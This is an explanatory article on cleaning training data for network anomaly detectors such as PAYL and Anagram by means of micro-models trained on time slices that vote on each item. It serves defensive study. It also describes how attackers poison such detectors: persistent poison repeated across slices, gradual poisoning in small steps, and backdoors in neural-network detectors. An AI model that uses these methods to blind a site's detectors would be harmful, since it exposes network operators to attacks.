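# Sanitizing anomaly sensor training data with micro-model voting and robust statistics

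## Anomaly sensors and why their training data is dirty

An anomaly sensor, or anomaly detector, is a program that builds a model of normal data and flags items that do not fit it. In network security, the items are usually packets, the small units in which computers exchange data. The main alternative is a signature-based detector, which compares traffic with patterns from known attacks. It has no pattern for a new attack (a "zero-day"), and attackers can automatically rewrite an old attack so that its bytes no longer match. An anomaly sensor needs only examples of normal traffic. But if those examples contain an attack, the attack becomes part of the model, and the sensor will probably let the same attack through later.

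Poisoning means placing data in a training set to change what the model learns. Sanitization means removing suspect items from the training data before fitting the final model. This is hard because the attacks in the data are almost never labeled.

### Why sensors learn from unlabeled traffic

There is too much traffic to check by hand. *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) used 500 hours of traffic from three hosts, about four million packets with content. An analyst who spent ten seconds on each packet would need roughly 11,000 hours, or more than five working years, and would still have to recognize attacks that nobody had yet described.

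Artificial traffic avoids this problem, since whoever generates it knows what each item is. But *Methodology for the Detection of Contaminated Training Datasets* (Medina-Arco, Magán-Carrión and colleagues, 2024) points out that it may not resemble the traffic of a real network. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory produced a well-known artificial set in 1999 for DARPA, the US defense research agency, including attack-free weeks for training. Cretu and colleagues reported a growing consensus that researchers should ignore future results based on it. Even a better generic set would not show what is normal at a particular site, because that depends on which services the site runs and who uses them. So in practice the sensor learns from whatever traffic the site receives, including attacks.

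### PAYL and Anagram

The main experiments on cleaning such data used two sensors from Columbia University, PAYL and Anagram. Both examine a packet's payload, the content it carries apart from the addresses and other delivery information in its header.

Wang and Stolfo, in *Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection*, built PAYL on byte frequencies. A byte can take 256 values. For each service and each payload length, PAYL records how frequent each value is on average and how much that frequency varies from packet to packet. It then scores a new packet by its distance from these averages:

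$$d = \sum_{i=0}^{255} \frac{|x_i - \bar{y}_i|}{\sigma_i + \alpha}$$

Here $x_i$ is the frequency of byte value $i$ in the new packet, $\bar{y}_i$ is its average in training, and $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation. The small constant $\alpha$ prevents division by zero when a byte's frequency never varied in training. A packet scores roughly 256 when the frequency of every byte value is one standard deviation from its average. Wang and Stolfo used 256 as the alarm threshold on live traffic.

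PAYL ignores the order of the bytes, so an attacker can pad a packet until its frequencies look ordinary. Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, in *Anagram*, responded with a sensor that models short sequences. An n-gram is a run of *n* adjacent bytes, and a window that slides along a string of *L* bytes one position at a time yields *L* − *n* + 1 of them. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 5-grams, while a packet contains perhaps a thousand, so training data is far too sparse for good frequency estimates. Anagram records only whether each n-gram has occurred at all. Its score is the share of a packet's n-grams that never occurred in training:

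$$\text{score} = \frac{N_{\text{new}}}{T}$$

where $N_{\text{new}}$ is the number of unseen n-grams and $T$ is the packet's total.

Anagram stores the record in a Bloom filter, a compact way to represent a set as a long row of bits, all initially zero. Several hash functions (fixed formulas that turn any input into a position in the row) each map an n-gram to a bit, and Anagram sets those bits to one. To look up an n-gram, the program checks whether all of its bits are one. A stored n-gram always tests as present. A new one occasionally does too, because other entries have set the same bits, but a large enough filter makes this rare. With three hash functions, a two-megabyte filter can hold about 5.6 million n-grams.

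The Columbia traffic contained attacks on phpBB, a program for running web forums. One of them made the server download a file and run it with the command `./criman`, which contains four 5-grams: `./cri`, `/crim`, `crima` and `riman`. If none of these occurred in training, the command scores 4/4, or 1. If the training data includes even one packet with this command, the filter holds all four 5-grams and the command scores 0, regardless of how many more copies there are. A related attack that ran a file with a different name would still contain a few new 5-grams, but the commands around the name would already count as known, which would lower the score of the whole packet.

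Anagram counts an n-gram as normal after seeing it once, which makes it accurate but also vulnerable to a single bad packet. Requiring two occurrences would discard a third of what the sensor had learned, since Wang and colleagues found that 33% of the distinct 5-grams in 90 hours of web traffic occurred exactly once. They also tried a version that used n-gram frequencies. With both versions set to catch every attack, the frequency version flagged 0.089% of legitimate packets, while the version that recorded only whether an n-gram had occurred flagged 0.006%.

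It takes more attack packets to shift PAYL's model. When packet number *N* + 1 arrives, the average frequency of each byte shifts by only 1/(*N* + 1) of the gap between the old average and the new packet. Attack packets also increase the standard deviation, which further lowers the score of later attacks. Suppose a byte value's frequency in an attack lies 20 standard deviations from normal, all attack packets are identical, and $\alpha$ is negligible. The byte then contributes 20 to the attack's score under a clean model, 19.6 if one training packet in 10,000 is an attack, 8.9 if one in 100 is, and 3.0 if one in ten is. A single attack packet therefore has almost no effect in a large training set, but an attacker can do real damage with far less than a majority of the packets. Because PAYL keeps a separate model for each payload length, what matters is the share of attacks among packets of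 similar length, which may be a small group.

Wang and Stolfo's own test is consistent with this. They trained PAYL on a day of traffic that contained the Code Red II worm and some buffer-overflow attacks (which send a program more data than it has room for), then ran the model on the same traffic. The model still flagged both the worm and the buffer-overflow attacks.

### What dirty data does to the two sensors

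A sensor's detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of legitimate items it flags. The table gives both rates for Cretu and colleagues' three hosts, without sanitization by voting. In the middle row, the sensor also had a list of n-grams from the rules of Snort, a widely used signature-based detector.

| Sensor | Rate | www1 | www | lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
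| Anagram | Detection | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | False positive | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Anagram with Snort signatures | Detection | 20.20% | 17.14% | 18.51% |
| | False positive | 0.04% | 0.29% | 0.05% |
| PAYL | Detection | 0% | 40% | 64.19% |
| | False positive | 0.84% | 6.02% | 64.14% |

Anagram missed every attack because its training data already contained them. Its low false positive rates can mislead on their own because attacks are so rare. *Data Sanitization*, an earlier paper by the same group (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues), gives the absolute numbers for www1. Of roughly 775,000 test packets, 99 belonged to attacks, and Anagram produced 544 false alerts and no true ones.

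PAYL also detected no attacks on www1, and its need for a large volume of training data does not explain that failure. On lists, it flagged attacks and legitimate packets at almost the same rate, so its alerts were worthless. Some of PAYL's failures were unrelated to dirty data, because some of these attacks had byte frequencies similar to the site's ordinary traffic.

The Snort row shows the result of the obvious first remedy, which is to filter out known attacks. Wang and colleagues had already conceded that Anagram is "not tolerant of noisy training". They proposed comparing training packets with n-grams from Snort rules and about 500 virus samples, and dropping any packet with more than 5% of its n-grams among them. Such a filter helps with attacks that reuse old code. On this traffic, signatures brought the detection rate to only about a fifth, so most of the cleaning has to be done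 by methods that need no prior description of the attack.

### Accidents, attackers and honest change

The contamination fraction is the share of training items that are attacks or other anomalies. Much contamination is accidental, because worms and scans reach every public server and some arrive during training.

The UGR'16 data set, recorded at a Spanish internet provider, contains a documented case of attacks hidden in training data. Its creators meant the traffic from March to June 2016 for training, and added their own attacks in July and August for testing. But botnet activity (traffic from a network of hijacked computers) had begun in the last days of May, and the original labels didn't include it. Medina-Arco and colleagues trained KitNET, a detector made of small neural networks, on growing portions of the data. After training on March and April, it caught 74% of the botnet attacks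 in the test months, but only 1% when May was included. Detection of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with requests, fell only from 64% to 56%. May may have differed from April in other ways too, but the size of the botnet drop suggests that the hidden botnet traffic caused it.

Attackers can also contaminate training data deliberately, which is called poisoning. MITRE's *Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion*, an entry in a public catalog of attack and defense techniques, describes crafted examples that lead a detector to treat an attacker's behavior as normal. When a system learns its rules from live traffic, the people who send that traffic can influence the rules, as *WAPP* (2026) notes for web application firewalls. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors, which are hidden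 weaknesses that only a particular trigger activates, in neural-network detectors by poisoning 0.001% of the training data, or one item in 100,000. Those networks learn differently from PAYL and Anagram, so the figure does not carry over directly, but it does show that a low contamination fraction does not guarantee safety.

Legitimate traffic also changes over time, which is usually called concept drift. Wang and Stolfo trained PAYL on traffic that a Columbia web server received in August 2003. The model flagged 0.0084% of the August packets but 1.3% of the September packets, about 150 times as many. Much of the increase came from PDF files that people uploaded during the student application season. A sensor that never updates will therefore produce more and more false alerts, and *Towards Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection Sensors* (Ciocarlie, 2010) argues that its model has to follow legitimate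 change. But every update gives an attacker another chance to influence the model. For this reason, *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) treats contamination of a fixed training set as a separate problem from poisoning of a detector that keeps learning in operation.

### Three ways of placing poison

If an attacker inserts 300 packets into 300 hours of training traffic, the contamination fraction is the same whenever the packets arrive. But which defenses could work depends on the timing.

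The attacker can send all 300 within an hour. Ordinary attacks also tend to come in short bursts. A worm spreads quickly, and then administrators patch or disconnect the infected machines, so its packets cluster in a small part of the record. Cretu and colleagues built their defense on this pattern, but noted that it can fail during a large denial-of-service attack or an outbreak of a worm as aggressive as Slammer, which spread across the internet in 2003.

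Alternatively, the attacker can send one packet an hour with the same content each time. This is persistent poison, which Cretu and colleagues call a long-lasting training attack. Against Anagram without any sanitization, the repetition adds nothing because the first packet is enough. Repetition helps against a defense designed for attacks confined to a few hours, because content that appears in every part of the record looks like a regular part of the site's traffic.

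Gradual poisoning retrains a sensor in steps small enough that each one passes the current model. For example, a sensor might flag Anagram scores above 0.1 and learn from every packet it accepts. An attack with 400 unseen n-grams out of 1,000 scores 0.4 and triggers an alert. But if the attacker first sends four harmless packets of the same size, each containing a different 100 of those n-grams, each packet scores 0.1 and passes. The sensor has then learned all 400, so the attack scores zero. Slow change can escape detectors even without an attacker. In simulated control tasks, *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) found that detection rates jumped from about 0% to about 100% once drift passed a certain intensity, and that this threshold varied with the detector and the environment.

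### Two families of defense

Defenses against dirty training data fall into two broad groups. One trains many models on different slices of the data and has them vote on each item, assuming that an attack has affected only a few slices. The other replaces averages and similar estimates with versions that limit how far outliers can shift the result, or trims the most extreme items during training.

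*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current official United States taxonomy, written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates data sanitization from robust training slightly differently. It defines training data sanitization as cleaning the training set before training begins, and credits Cretu and colleagues with the first such procedure for unlabeled data. Robust training covers changes to the learning algorithm itself, including trimming and the use of groups of models that vote on new items after deployment. Voting therefore appears in both categories, depending on whether it cleans the data or makes the final predictions.

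NIST lists these two categories as mitigations for availability poisoning, which degrades a model's performance overall. It notes that such attacks usually show up in standard performance figures. But a sensor that has learned one attack as normal may still handle everything else correctly, and without labels no one can measure its detection rate. The harm is closer to what NIST calls targeted poisoning, which changes the model's output on a few chosen items and which NIST describes as notoriously hard to defend against. In its discussion of backdoors, NIST adds that sanitization works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the training data, and less well against stealthy poisoning.

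## Micro-models: slicing training data by time and voting on each item

An attack that lasts a few hours contaminates only a few hours of training data, so a sensor trained on any other part of the record should still flag it. Cretu and colleagues use this idea to clean training data. They train many small copies of the sensor, called micro-models, each on a different stretch of time, and remove the items that too many of them flag as abnormal.

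The method needs no labels and no description of any attack. It also works with many kinds of sensor because it does not need access to their internals. Ciocarlie says the sensor must be able to train on a continuous stretch of data, produce a self-contained model from it, and use that model to classify a new item as normal or abnormal.

### The algorithm

The first step is to cut the training record into *N* consecutive slices of equal duration *g*. The sensor then trains on each slice separately, which gives micro-models $M_1$ to $M_N$. Cretu and colleagues split 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices, which gave them 100 micro-models.

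In the second step, every micro-model tests every item. The label $L_{j,i}$ is 1 if micro-model $M_i$ flags item $P_j$ as abnormal, and 0 if it accepts the item. The item's score is the weighted share of micro-models that flagged it:

$$\text{SCORE}(P_j) = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, L_{j,i}, \qquad W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i$$

The third step keeps items whose score is at most the vote threshold *V* and removes the rest from the training data. The sensor then trains a sanitized model on the kept items and an abnormal model on the removed ones. The site uses the sanitized model to check new traffic, and it can send the abnormal model to other sites to help them clean their own data.

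The micro-models can vote on the data they learned from or on a second batch. Cretu and colleagues used a second batch, the 100 hours that followed the first 300. Using a second batch suits a site that cannot store weeks of raw traffic, because the site can train each micro-model as the packets arrive, then discard the packets and keep the model, which takes up far less space.

Simple voting gives every micro-model the same weight. Weighted voting sets $w_i$ to the number of packets in slice *i*, so a micro-model trained on a busy afternoon counts for more than one trained on a quiet night. Suppose 50 of 100 slices fall in the daytime and hold 9,000 packets each, while the 50 night slices hold 1,000 each. A page that people visit in every daytime slice but never at night scores 0.50 under simple voting and 0.10 under weighted voting.

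Weighted voting did slightly better on the www1 host, but attack packets also count toward the weights. Suppose each of 100 slices holds 10,000 packets, and an attacker adds 900,000 identical packets to each of two slices. The attack scores 0.98 under simple voting, however many packets the attacker adds to those slices, but only 0.35 under weighted voting. That would be low enough for the attack to stay in the training data at some of the thresholds that Cretu and colleagues used.

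### Regular traffic and rare traffic

Under simple voting, content that a share *p* of the micro-models accept scores 1 − *p*. It stays in the training data if *p* is at least 1 − *V*. The method therefore assumes that no single attack reaches that many slices. Cretu and colleagues write this condition as

$$1 - V > N_p$$

where $N_p$ is the largest share of micro-models that any one attack has poisoned.

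With 100 slices and *V* = 0.35, content stays only if at least 65 micro-models classify it as normal. If a worm hit the site during two slices and those two micro-models learned it as normal, the other 98 would flag it, so it would score 0.98 and the vote would remove it. The vote would also remove a legitimate page that only 40 micro-models classify as normal because few people request it, since it would score 0.60. Content that 70 micro-models classify as normal scores 0.30 and stays, whether it is the site's search form or an attack that someone has repeated every few hours for two weeks.

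The vote therefore measures how regularly content appears over time, not whether it is malicious. An attacker can exploit this with persistent poison, which a later section covers. The sanitized model also leaves out rare legitimate traffic.

Cretu and colleagues consider some of this removal useful. The random strings in cookies and form submissions are harmless, but they don't show what the site's traffic normally looks like, and storing them enlarges the model for no benefit. In their 2007 workshop paper, though, they conceded that removing rare legitimate events might raise the false positive rate.

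Judging by the sizes of the models, the vote seems to remove a lot of legitimate material. For www1, Cretu and colleagues report about 2.29 million n-grams in the abnormal model, against 1.16 million in a sanitized model of the same host. A full-sized packet carries about 1,460 bytes, so it contains fewer than 1,460 5-grams. If the traffic they cleaned held about as many attack packets as the test traffic (99), attacks could account for at most about 6% of the abnormal model.

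Voting on a second batch can also remove legitimate new content. If a site launches a new section in hour 301, none of the micro-models was trained on it. Unless its pages closely resemble older ones, they score 1.00 and are removed from the training data, however popular they are.

A micro-model can also accept content it has never seen. In these experiments, Anagram flagged a packet only if more than 40% of its n-grams were new. A packet with 700 familiar n-grams and 300 from a new attack would therefore pass all 100 micro-models and score zero. Without a second safeguard, the sanitized model would then learn the 300 attack n-grams. For Anagram, Cretu and colleagues also deleted from the sanitized model any n-gram they considered abnormal, but this helps only if the attack n-grams also appear in a packet that fails the vote.

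### Results on three university hosts

The 500 hours of traffic came from three servers at Columbia's computer science department. The host www served the department's home page and services such as a directory and search engines. The host www1 served students' home pages, and a third host, lists, handled mailing lists. Cretu and colleagues built the micro-models from the first 300 hours, built the sanitized model from the next 100, and tested on the last 100. They then swapped the last two blocks and repeated the experiment.

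The test traffic contained 99 attack packets among about 775,000 on www1, 70 among 656,000 on www, and 81 among 26,000 on lists. The table shows each rate without and with sanitization, for three-hour slices and values of *V* between 0.15 and 0.45.

| Sensor | Rate | www1 | www | lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram | Detection | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% |
| | False positive | 0.07% → 0.10% | 0.01% → 0.34% | 0.04% → 0.10% |
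| PAYL | Detection | 0% → 76.76% | 40% → 61% | 64.19% → 86.54% |
| | False positive | 0.84% → 6.64% | 6.02% → 10.43% | 64.14% → 2.40% |

Anagram missed every attack packet before sanitization and detected all of them afterward. False alerts also increased, as one would expect from a model that no longer includes rare pages. They rose from 544 to 776 on www1, and the rates imply an increase from about 66 to about 2,200 on www.

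Cretu and colleagues summarize performance as the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, which gives sanitized Anagram a value of 1,000 on www1. This ratio doesn't account for how rare attacks are. There were still about eight false alerts for every attack packet on www1, and about 32 on www. True alerts outnumbered false ones (by roughly 81 to 26) only on lists, which receives little traffic.

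They argue that false alerts matter less if no person has to read them. In their design, flagged packets go to a shadow sensor, a heavily monitored copy of the server that processes each packet and reports whether it was an attack. With one of the two monitoring tools they considered, requests take 44 times as long, so if a share *f* of legitimate requests goes to the copy, the average request takes (1 − *f*) + 44*f* times as long as usual. At Anagram's false positive rates, the average request would take about 4% longer on www1 and 15% longer on www. At PAYL's rate on www, it would take 5.5 times as long.

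A shadow sensor also can't replace the vote, because it detects only certain classes of attack and its data has to stay synchronized with the real server's.

Ciocarlie later found an easier way to reduce false alerts. Requests that produce an error page are probably not part of the site's regular business, so Ciocarlie moved them into the abnormal model before the vote. On about 85 hours of www1 traffic, this cut false alerts from 181 to 120. The method is less reliable for filtering out attacks, since a server may respond normally to an attack that succeeds.

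### PAYL's weaker results

Sanitization helped PAYL less. On www, detection rose by half, but false positives rose by even more in relative terms. On www1, the false positive rate of 6.64% implies about 51,000 false alerts for 76 detected attack packets. (The 2007 workshop paper gives 70,392 false alerts, which does not match its own percentage.)

Cleaning the training data could not help detect the attacks whose byte frequencies looked ordinary. PAYL also needs more data per slice than Anagram, because three hours of traffic may contain too few packets of a given length to train that length's model.

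The lists host looks like an exception, because sanitization improved both rates there, and false positives fell from 64.14% to 2.40%. Cretu and colleagues traced the high initial rate to a single packet length, 161 bytes. The unsanitized sensor's model for that length caused many false alerts. The vote removed the packets of that length from training, so the sanitized sensor had no model for it and used the one for the nearest available length, 178 bytes, which fit the legitimate packets better. Much of the improvement on lists therefore seems to be a lucky side effect, and there is little reason to expect it elsewhere.

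### The "5-fold" improvement

Cretu and colleagues report a 5-fold increase in the average detection rate, and Ciocarlie repeats that the sanitized model detects about five times as many attack packets as the unsanitized one. They do not specify which averages they compare. The baseline cannot be unsanitized Anagram alone, because its detection rate was zero. PAYL's average over the three hosts rose from 34.7% to 74.8%, a factor of only 2.2.

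Two comparisons give an increase in detection of about a factor of five. Sanitization raised the average detection rate across both sensors and all three hosts from 17.4% to 87.4%, a factor of 5.0. Anagram with Snort signatures detected 18.6% on average, against 100% for sanitized Anagram, a factor of 5.4. The first comparison fits the paper's wording better, since the paper refers to an unsanitized model and doesn't mention signatures. But it averages two very different results: Anagram's detection rate rose from 0% to 100%, while PAYL's roughly doubled.

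### Injected worms

The only attacks in the recorded traffic were on phpBB forums, so Cretu and colleagues also injected four worms: Code Red, Code Red II, a WebDAV worm, and one that exploits a buffer overflow in nsiislog.dll. After training on sanitized data, the sensors recognized every instance.

This broadens the range of attacks tested, but each worm still appeared in only a small fraction of the slices, which is the situation the method was designed for. Part of PAYL's result may also have little to do with sanitization, because PAYL flagged Code Red II in Wang and Stolfo's earlier test even after training on it.

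### Fewer micro-models

The vote needs a long record. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2007), in *STAND*, a technical report named after their Sanitization Tool for ANomaly Detection, tested what happens when only some of the 100 micro-models vote. They used Anagram on www1 with weighted voting and *V* = 0.45, and started each selection at a random point in the record. (An unrelated self-tuning detector, WPI's *STAND*, has the same name.)

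| Micro-models | Hours of traffic | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 0.0986% | 100% |
| 75 | 225 | 0.1188% | 100% |
| 50 | 150 | 0.1305% | 100% |
| 25 | 75 | 0.1602% | 91.91% |
| 10 | 30 | 0.3025% | 100% |
| 1 | 3 | 99.3159% | 100% |

With ten micro-models, the false positive rate was about three times as high as with 100. A simple calculation shows why a smaller vote makes more mistakes. Suppose a legitimate page has a 65% chance of appearing in any given slice, independently of the other slices, and all votes count equally. At *V* = 0.45, the page stays if at least 55% of the micro-models were trained on it. The chance that the vote wrongly removes it is under 2% with 100 micro-models and about 25% with ten.

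The dip in detection at 25 micro-models is probably due to chance. Ciocarlie notes that detection can vary with the starting point when few micro-models vote. The perfect detection rate with a single micro-model is meaningless because the sensor flagged almost every packet.

Each slice must be long enough to give its micro-model sufficient traffic, or the model will flag legitimate items. But longer slices are fewer in number, so an attack reaches a larger share of them. Three hours worked best for both sensors, although for Anagram at *V* = 0.45, any length from three to twelve hours did equally well.

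The sensor's alarm threshold matters too. If the threshold allows more unfamiliar content, the vote removes less, so the sanitized model grows and raises fewer false alerts, but eventually it also detects fewer attacks. Cretu and colleagues found good values for all these settings by comparing results on traffic whose attacks they already knew. A site with unlabeled data can't do this, so the next section describes how it might choose the slice length and vote threshold automatically.

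### Weaknesses in the evidence

The 100% detection rate is less conclusive than it sounds, because the 250 attack packets in the three test sets came from only four attacks, called mirela, cbac, nikon and criman. Packets from the same attack resemble each other, so a sensor that catches one is likely to catch the others. If each attack counts as a single trial, and the four are treated as a random sample of the attacks a site might face, then detecting all four is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true detection rate as low as 47%.

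The main detection results also cover only attacks that were in Anagram's training data. Anagram had missed these attacks because it was trained on them, and sanitization restored its ability to detect them. An attack that first appears after training can't have poisoned the model this way, so Anagram might well flag it even without sanitization. Cretu and colleagues write that their method increases the chance of detecting zero-day attacks. That is plausible where a new attack shares content with one in the training data, but their main results don't measure it.

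Nobody knows how many attacks the traffic contained. Cretu and colleagues and Ciocarlie both acknowledge that establishing ground truth for a realistic data set is infeasible, and that their rates apply only to the class of attacks they observed. If they did not recognize an attack, missing it did not lower a sensor's score, and detecting it counted as a false positive.

The results are probably somewhat better than a new site should expect, because Cretu and colleagues chose the values of *V* that maximized detection, which required labeled attacks. Swapping the two 100-hour blocks offers some protection against a lucky split, but the attacks and hosts stayed the same.

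Their account of the best value is also inconsistent. They give a range of 0.15 to 0.45 for the main results. In their closer analysis of www and lists, they report that the best case is *V* = 0.01, and yet they describe the best values as nearly the same for all three hosts. With 100 micro-models and simple voting, these settings are very different:

| *V* | Micro-models that must accept an item |
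|---|---|
| 0.45 | 55 |
| 0.35 | 65 |
| 0.15 | 85 |
| 0.01 | 99 |

An attacker has to get the same content into 55 slices at a threshold of 0.45 and into 99 at 0.01, which is much harder. But at 0.01, a legitimate page that nobody requests during two quiet nights would also fail the test. It is hard to judge how safe the method is or how many false alerts it will cause without knowing which threshold a site should use.

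### Eleven weeks of live traffic

A later study gives some idea of how the tool behaves outside these 500 hours. In *Cross-domain Collaborative Anomaly Detection*, Boggs, Hiremagalore and colleagues ran STAND with Anagram, using automatically chosen settings, on eleven weeks of traffic to university web servers in late 2010. The study used much more data, over 180 million packets, with no injected attacks. It isn't an independent replication, because two of its four authors, Stavrou and Stolfo, had worked on the original method.

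On its own, the sensor at Columbia produced about 83 new distinct alerts a day, which is a lot for a person to check. The study's main purpose was to reduce this number by comparing alerts between sites. Many of the remaining false alerts came from legitimate but rarely used services, such as the administration pages of isolated WordPress blogs. Another frequent source was a Microsoft Office browser plug-in that sent its own unusual requests. Voting on regularity removes this kind of rare but harmless traffic from the training data.

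The opposite failure also occurred in some periods, when the micro-models voted to keep everything and left the abnormal model empty. Boggs and colleagues call this behavior strange and do not fully explain it.

They also had to simplify the traffic before the sensor could learn it. They examined only the text that users submit in GET requests (the ordinary requests for a page), removed digits, and converted capitals to lowercase. They left out POST requests, which typically send the contents of a form, because the sensor could not model such varied content accurately. POST requests made up only 0.34% of the total, but the sensor would have missed any attack sent in one.

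### Earlier and later voting filters

Cretu and colleagues published the algorithm in a 2007 workshop paper, with results only for www1. The 2008 paper added results for the other two hosts and the exchange of models between sites. Combining many models is an older idea. In bagging, which Cretu and colleagues cite as a related method, each model trains on a random sample of the data and the models then vote on new items.

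Random samples would not work, though. Suppose an attacker sends 300 copies of an attack within one hour. Slicing the data by time puts them all in one or two of the 100 slices, and the attack scores at least 0.98. Dividing the packets at random into 100 groups would instead put at least one copy in about 95 of them. One copy is enough to poison Anagram, so the attack would score about 0.05 and stay in the training data.

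The closest precedent for cleaning data by vote is a method for finding wrong labels, which Brodley and Friedl first tested in 1996 and developed further in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (1999). They divide labeled data into parts, train several learning algorithms on all but one part, and use the classifiers to predict the labels of the part left out. A majority filter discards an item if more than half of the classifiers disagree with its label, while a consensus filter discards it only if all of them do.

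Brodley and Friedl corrupted 14.2% of the training labels in satellite land-cover data. The accuracy of a nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, fell from 87.3% to 76.5%. It recovered to 85.0% with the majority filter and 82.8% with the consensus filter.

The majority filter discards more good items than the consensus filter but keeps fewer bad ones. Suppose three classifiers each misjudge 20% of items, independently of one another. The majority filter then discards 10.4% of the good items and keeps 10.4% of the bad ones. The consensus filter discards only 0.8% of the good items but keeps 48.8% of the bad ones. Brodley and Friedl therefore recommend consensus when data is scarce and majority voting when it is plentiful. In micro-model terms, a majority filter has *V* = 0.5 and a consensus filter has *V* just below 1. Cretu and colleagues'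 vote, at *V* = 0.35, is stricter than either.

These calculations depend on the classifiers making independent mistakes, but the mistakes of micro-models often aren't independent. If a page gets one visit a month, almost all of the micro-models will flag it for the same reason, and adding more of them will not help. Brodley and Friedl face a similar difficulty, since a correctly labeled exception can look just like an error. But their data is labeled, so the classifiers' predictions can be compared with the labels, while micro-models have only the content and the times at which it appeared.

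Later work applies the idea to labeled data again. In *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise*, Tittelfitz (2023) credits Cretu and colleagues with what seems to be the first use of such a vote. He applies it to fraud cases at Amazon Web Services that are labeled "legitimate", in order to measure a fraud detector's false positive rate. If the detector cleans its own test labels, it relabels many of its false positives as fraud, and the measured rate is too low. A vote among separate, weaker models reduces this problem.

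Tittelfitz chooses the threshold so that the share of items labeled as fraud after cleaning matches a known fraud rate, which a company can estimate by having experts check a sample. Tittelfitz warns that without such an estimate, a majority vote may remove too much, a consensus vote may remove too little, and there may be no way to verify in advance how well any threshold in between will work.

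## Setting slice length and vote threshold without labels

Cretu and colleagues needed known attacks to tune the slice length and vote threshold. In 2009, Cretu-Ciocarlie, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, proposed rules that choose both settings from the unlabeled traffic itself. (The lead author is the same person, under a later name.)

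### The trade-off in slice length

A short slice confines an attack to few micro-models. A two-hour attack in 300 hours of traffic overlaps at most three of the 300 one-hour slices, but it can overlap two of the three 100-hour slices if it crosses a boundary. At a vote threshold of 0.35, the attack would then stay in the training data because only one of the three micro-models would flag it.

But very short slices leave the micro-models undertrained, so the aim is to find the shortest slice that still gives each model a representative sample of the site's traffic.

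Another drawback of long slices is that the threshold has less effect on how many packets the vote keeps. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues saw this on www1 when they tried lengths from 1 to 100 hours. The longer slices produced fewer micro-models, which were also more alike.

### Closing a slice when new content levels off

Wang and colleagues had faced a similar question when deciding how long to train the Anagram sensor before using it. They measured how much new content appeared in each successive batch of 10,000 packets, and considered the model ready once that rate was low and stable. On their traffic, the false positive rate stopped improving much after about four days.

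The 2009 method applies this idea to each micro-model. It reads the traffic in ten-minute windows and after each one estimates the likelihood of seeing new content:

$$L_i = \frac{r_i}{N_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the number of distinct n-grams that first appear in window *i*, and $N_i$ is the number of distinct n-grams seen since the slice began. If the first window contains 50,000 distinct 5-grams, all of them are new and $L_1$ is 1. If the second window adds another 20,000, $L_2$ is 20,000/70,000, or about 0.29.

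Once there are ten values, the program fits a line, $L'(t) = a + bt$, to the latest ten by least squares. It closes the slice when the slope *b* is below 0.01 in absolute value and the standard deviation of the ten values is below 0.1. The second condition is needed because values that swing up and down can also have a flat trend line. The program then restarts the count for the next slice.

The code in Ciocarlie's thesis numbers the ten points from 1 to 10, so the slope is the change per window. A slice therefore stays open while *L* is falling by more than about one percentage point every ten minutes.

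The resulting slices averaged 2 hours and 22 minutes on www1 (standard deviation about 22 minutes) and 2 hours and 20 minutes on lists (about 14 minutes). At these lengths, 300 hours of traffic give roughly 127 micro-models, compared with 100 with the hand-picked slice length of three hours.

### Why the two hosts got almost the same length

The two averages are surprisingly close, since www1 received about 30 times as many packets as lists did in the test period. This is probably because $L_i$ is a ratio. If one host has 30 times as much new content as another in every window, both have the same values of $L_i$, and the rule closes their slices at the same moments.

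The rule is also not very sensitive to how quickly new content declines. The table shows when it would close a slice under three simple assumptions about steady traffic.

| Growth in distinct 5-grams | Windows | Slice length |
|---|---|---|
| None after the first window | 11 | 1 h 50 min |
| In proportion to the square root of time | 13 | 2 h 10 min |
| Constant rate, never tailing off | 16 | 2 h 40 min |

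In the last row, the site produces as much new content in the sixteenth window as in the first, so its model is still far from complete. But *L* falls anyway (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on) because the total in the denominator keeps growing, and eventually the curve is flat enough to pass. Both measured averages lie within the range in the table. Real traffic rises and falls during the day, which could explain the variation between slices.

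The slice length therefore seems to depend mainly on the choice of ten-minute windows. With one-minute windows and the same growth patterns, the rule would close slices after 11 to 16 minutes. The rule has largely replaced the manual choice of slice length with a manual choice of window length.

The rule also doesn't guarantee enough data for every sensor. If the training traffic arrived at the same rate as the test traffic, a slice held about 18,000 packets on www1 but only about 600 on lists. Even the smaller slices were evidently enough for Anagram, but PAYL needs a separate model for each payload length and would often have had no more than one or two packets per length. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues describe their approach as independent of the sensor, but they tested it only with Anagram.

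### Choosing the vote threshold

Let *P*(*V*) be the number of packets that the vote keeps at threshold *V*. *P*(0) counts the packets that every micro-model accepts, and *P*(1) those that at least one accepts. The threshold matters only for the packets in between, on which the micro-models disagree. The method therefore rescales the count to cover only these disputed packets:

$$p(V) = \frac{P(V) - P(0)}{P(1) - P(0)}$$

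As *V* rises from 0 to 1, so does *p*(*V*). The rule picks the *V* that maximizes *p*(*V*) − *V*, which trades off admitting more disputed packets against keeping the threshold low. Raising *V* by 0.01 is worthwhile only if it admits more than 1% of the disputed packets.

Suppose the micro-models disagree about 3,000 packets, of which 2,400 score 0.35, 300 score 0.60 and 300 score 0.90. At *V* = 0.35 the vote keeps 80% of them, so *p*(*V*) − *V* is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45. The difference falls to 0.30 at *V* = 0.60 and 0.10 at *V* = 0.90, so the rule sets *V* to 0.35.

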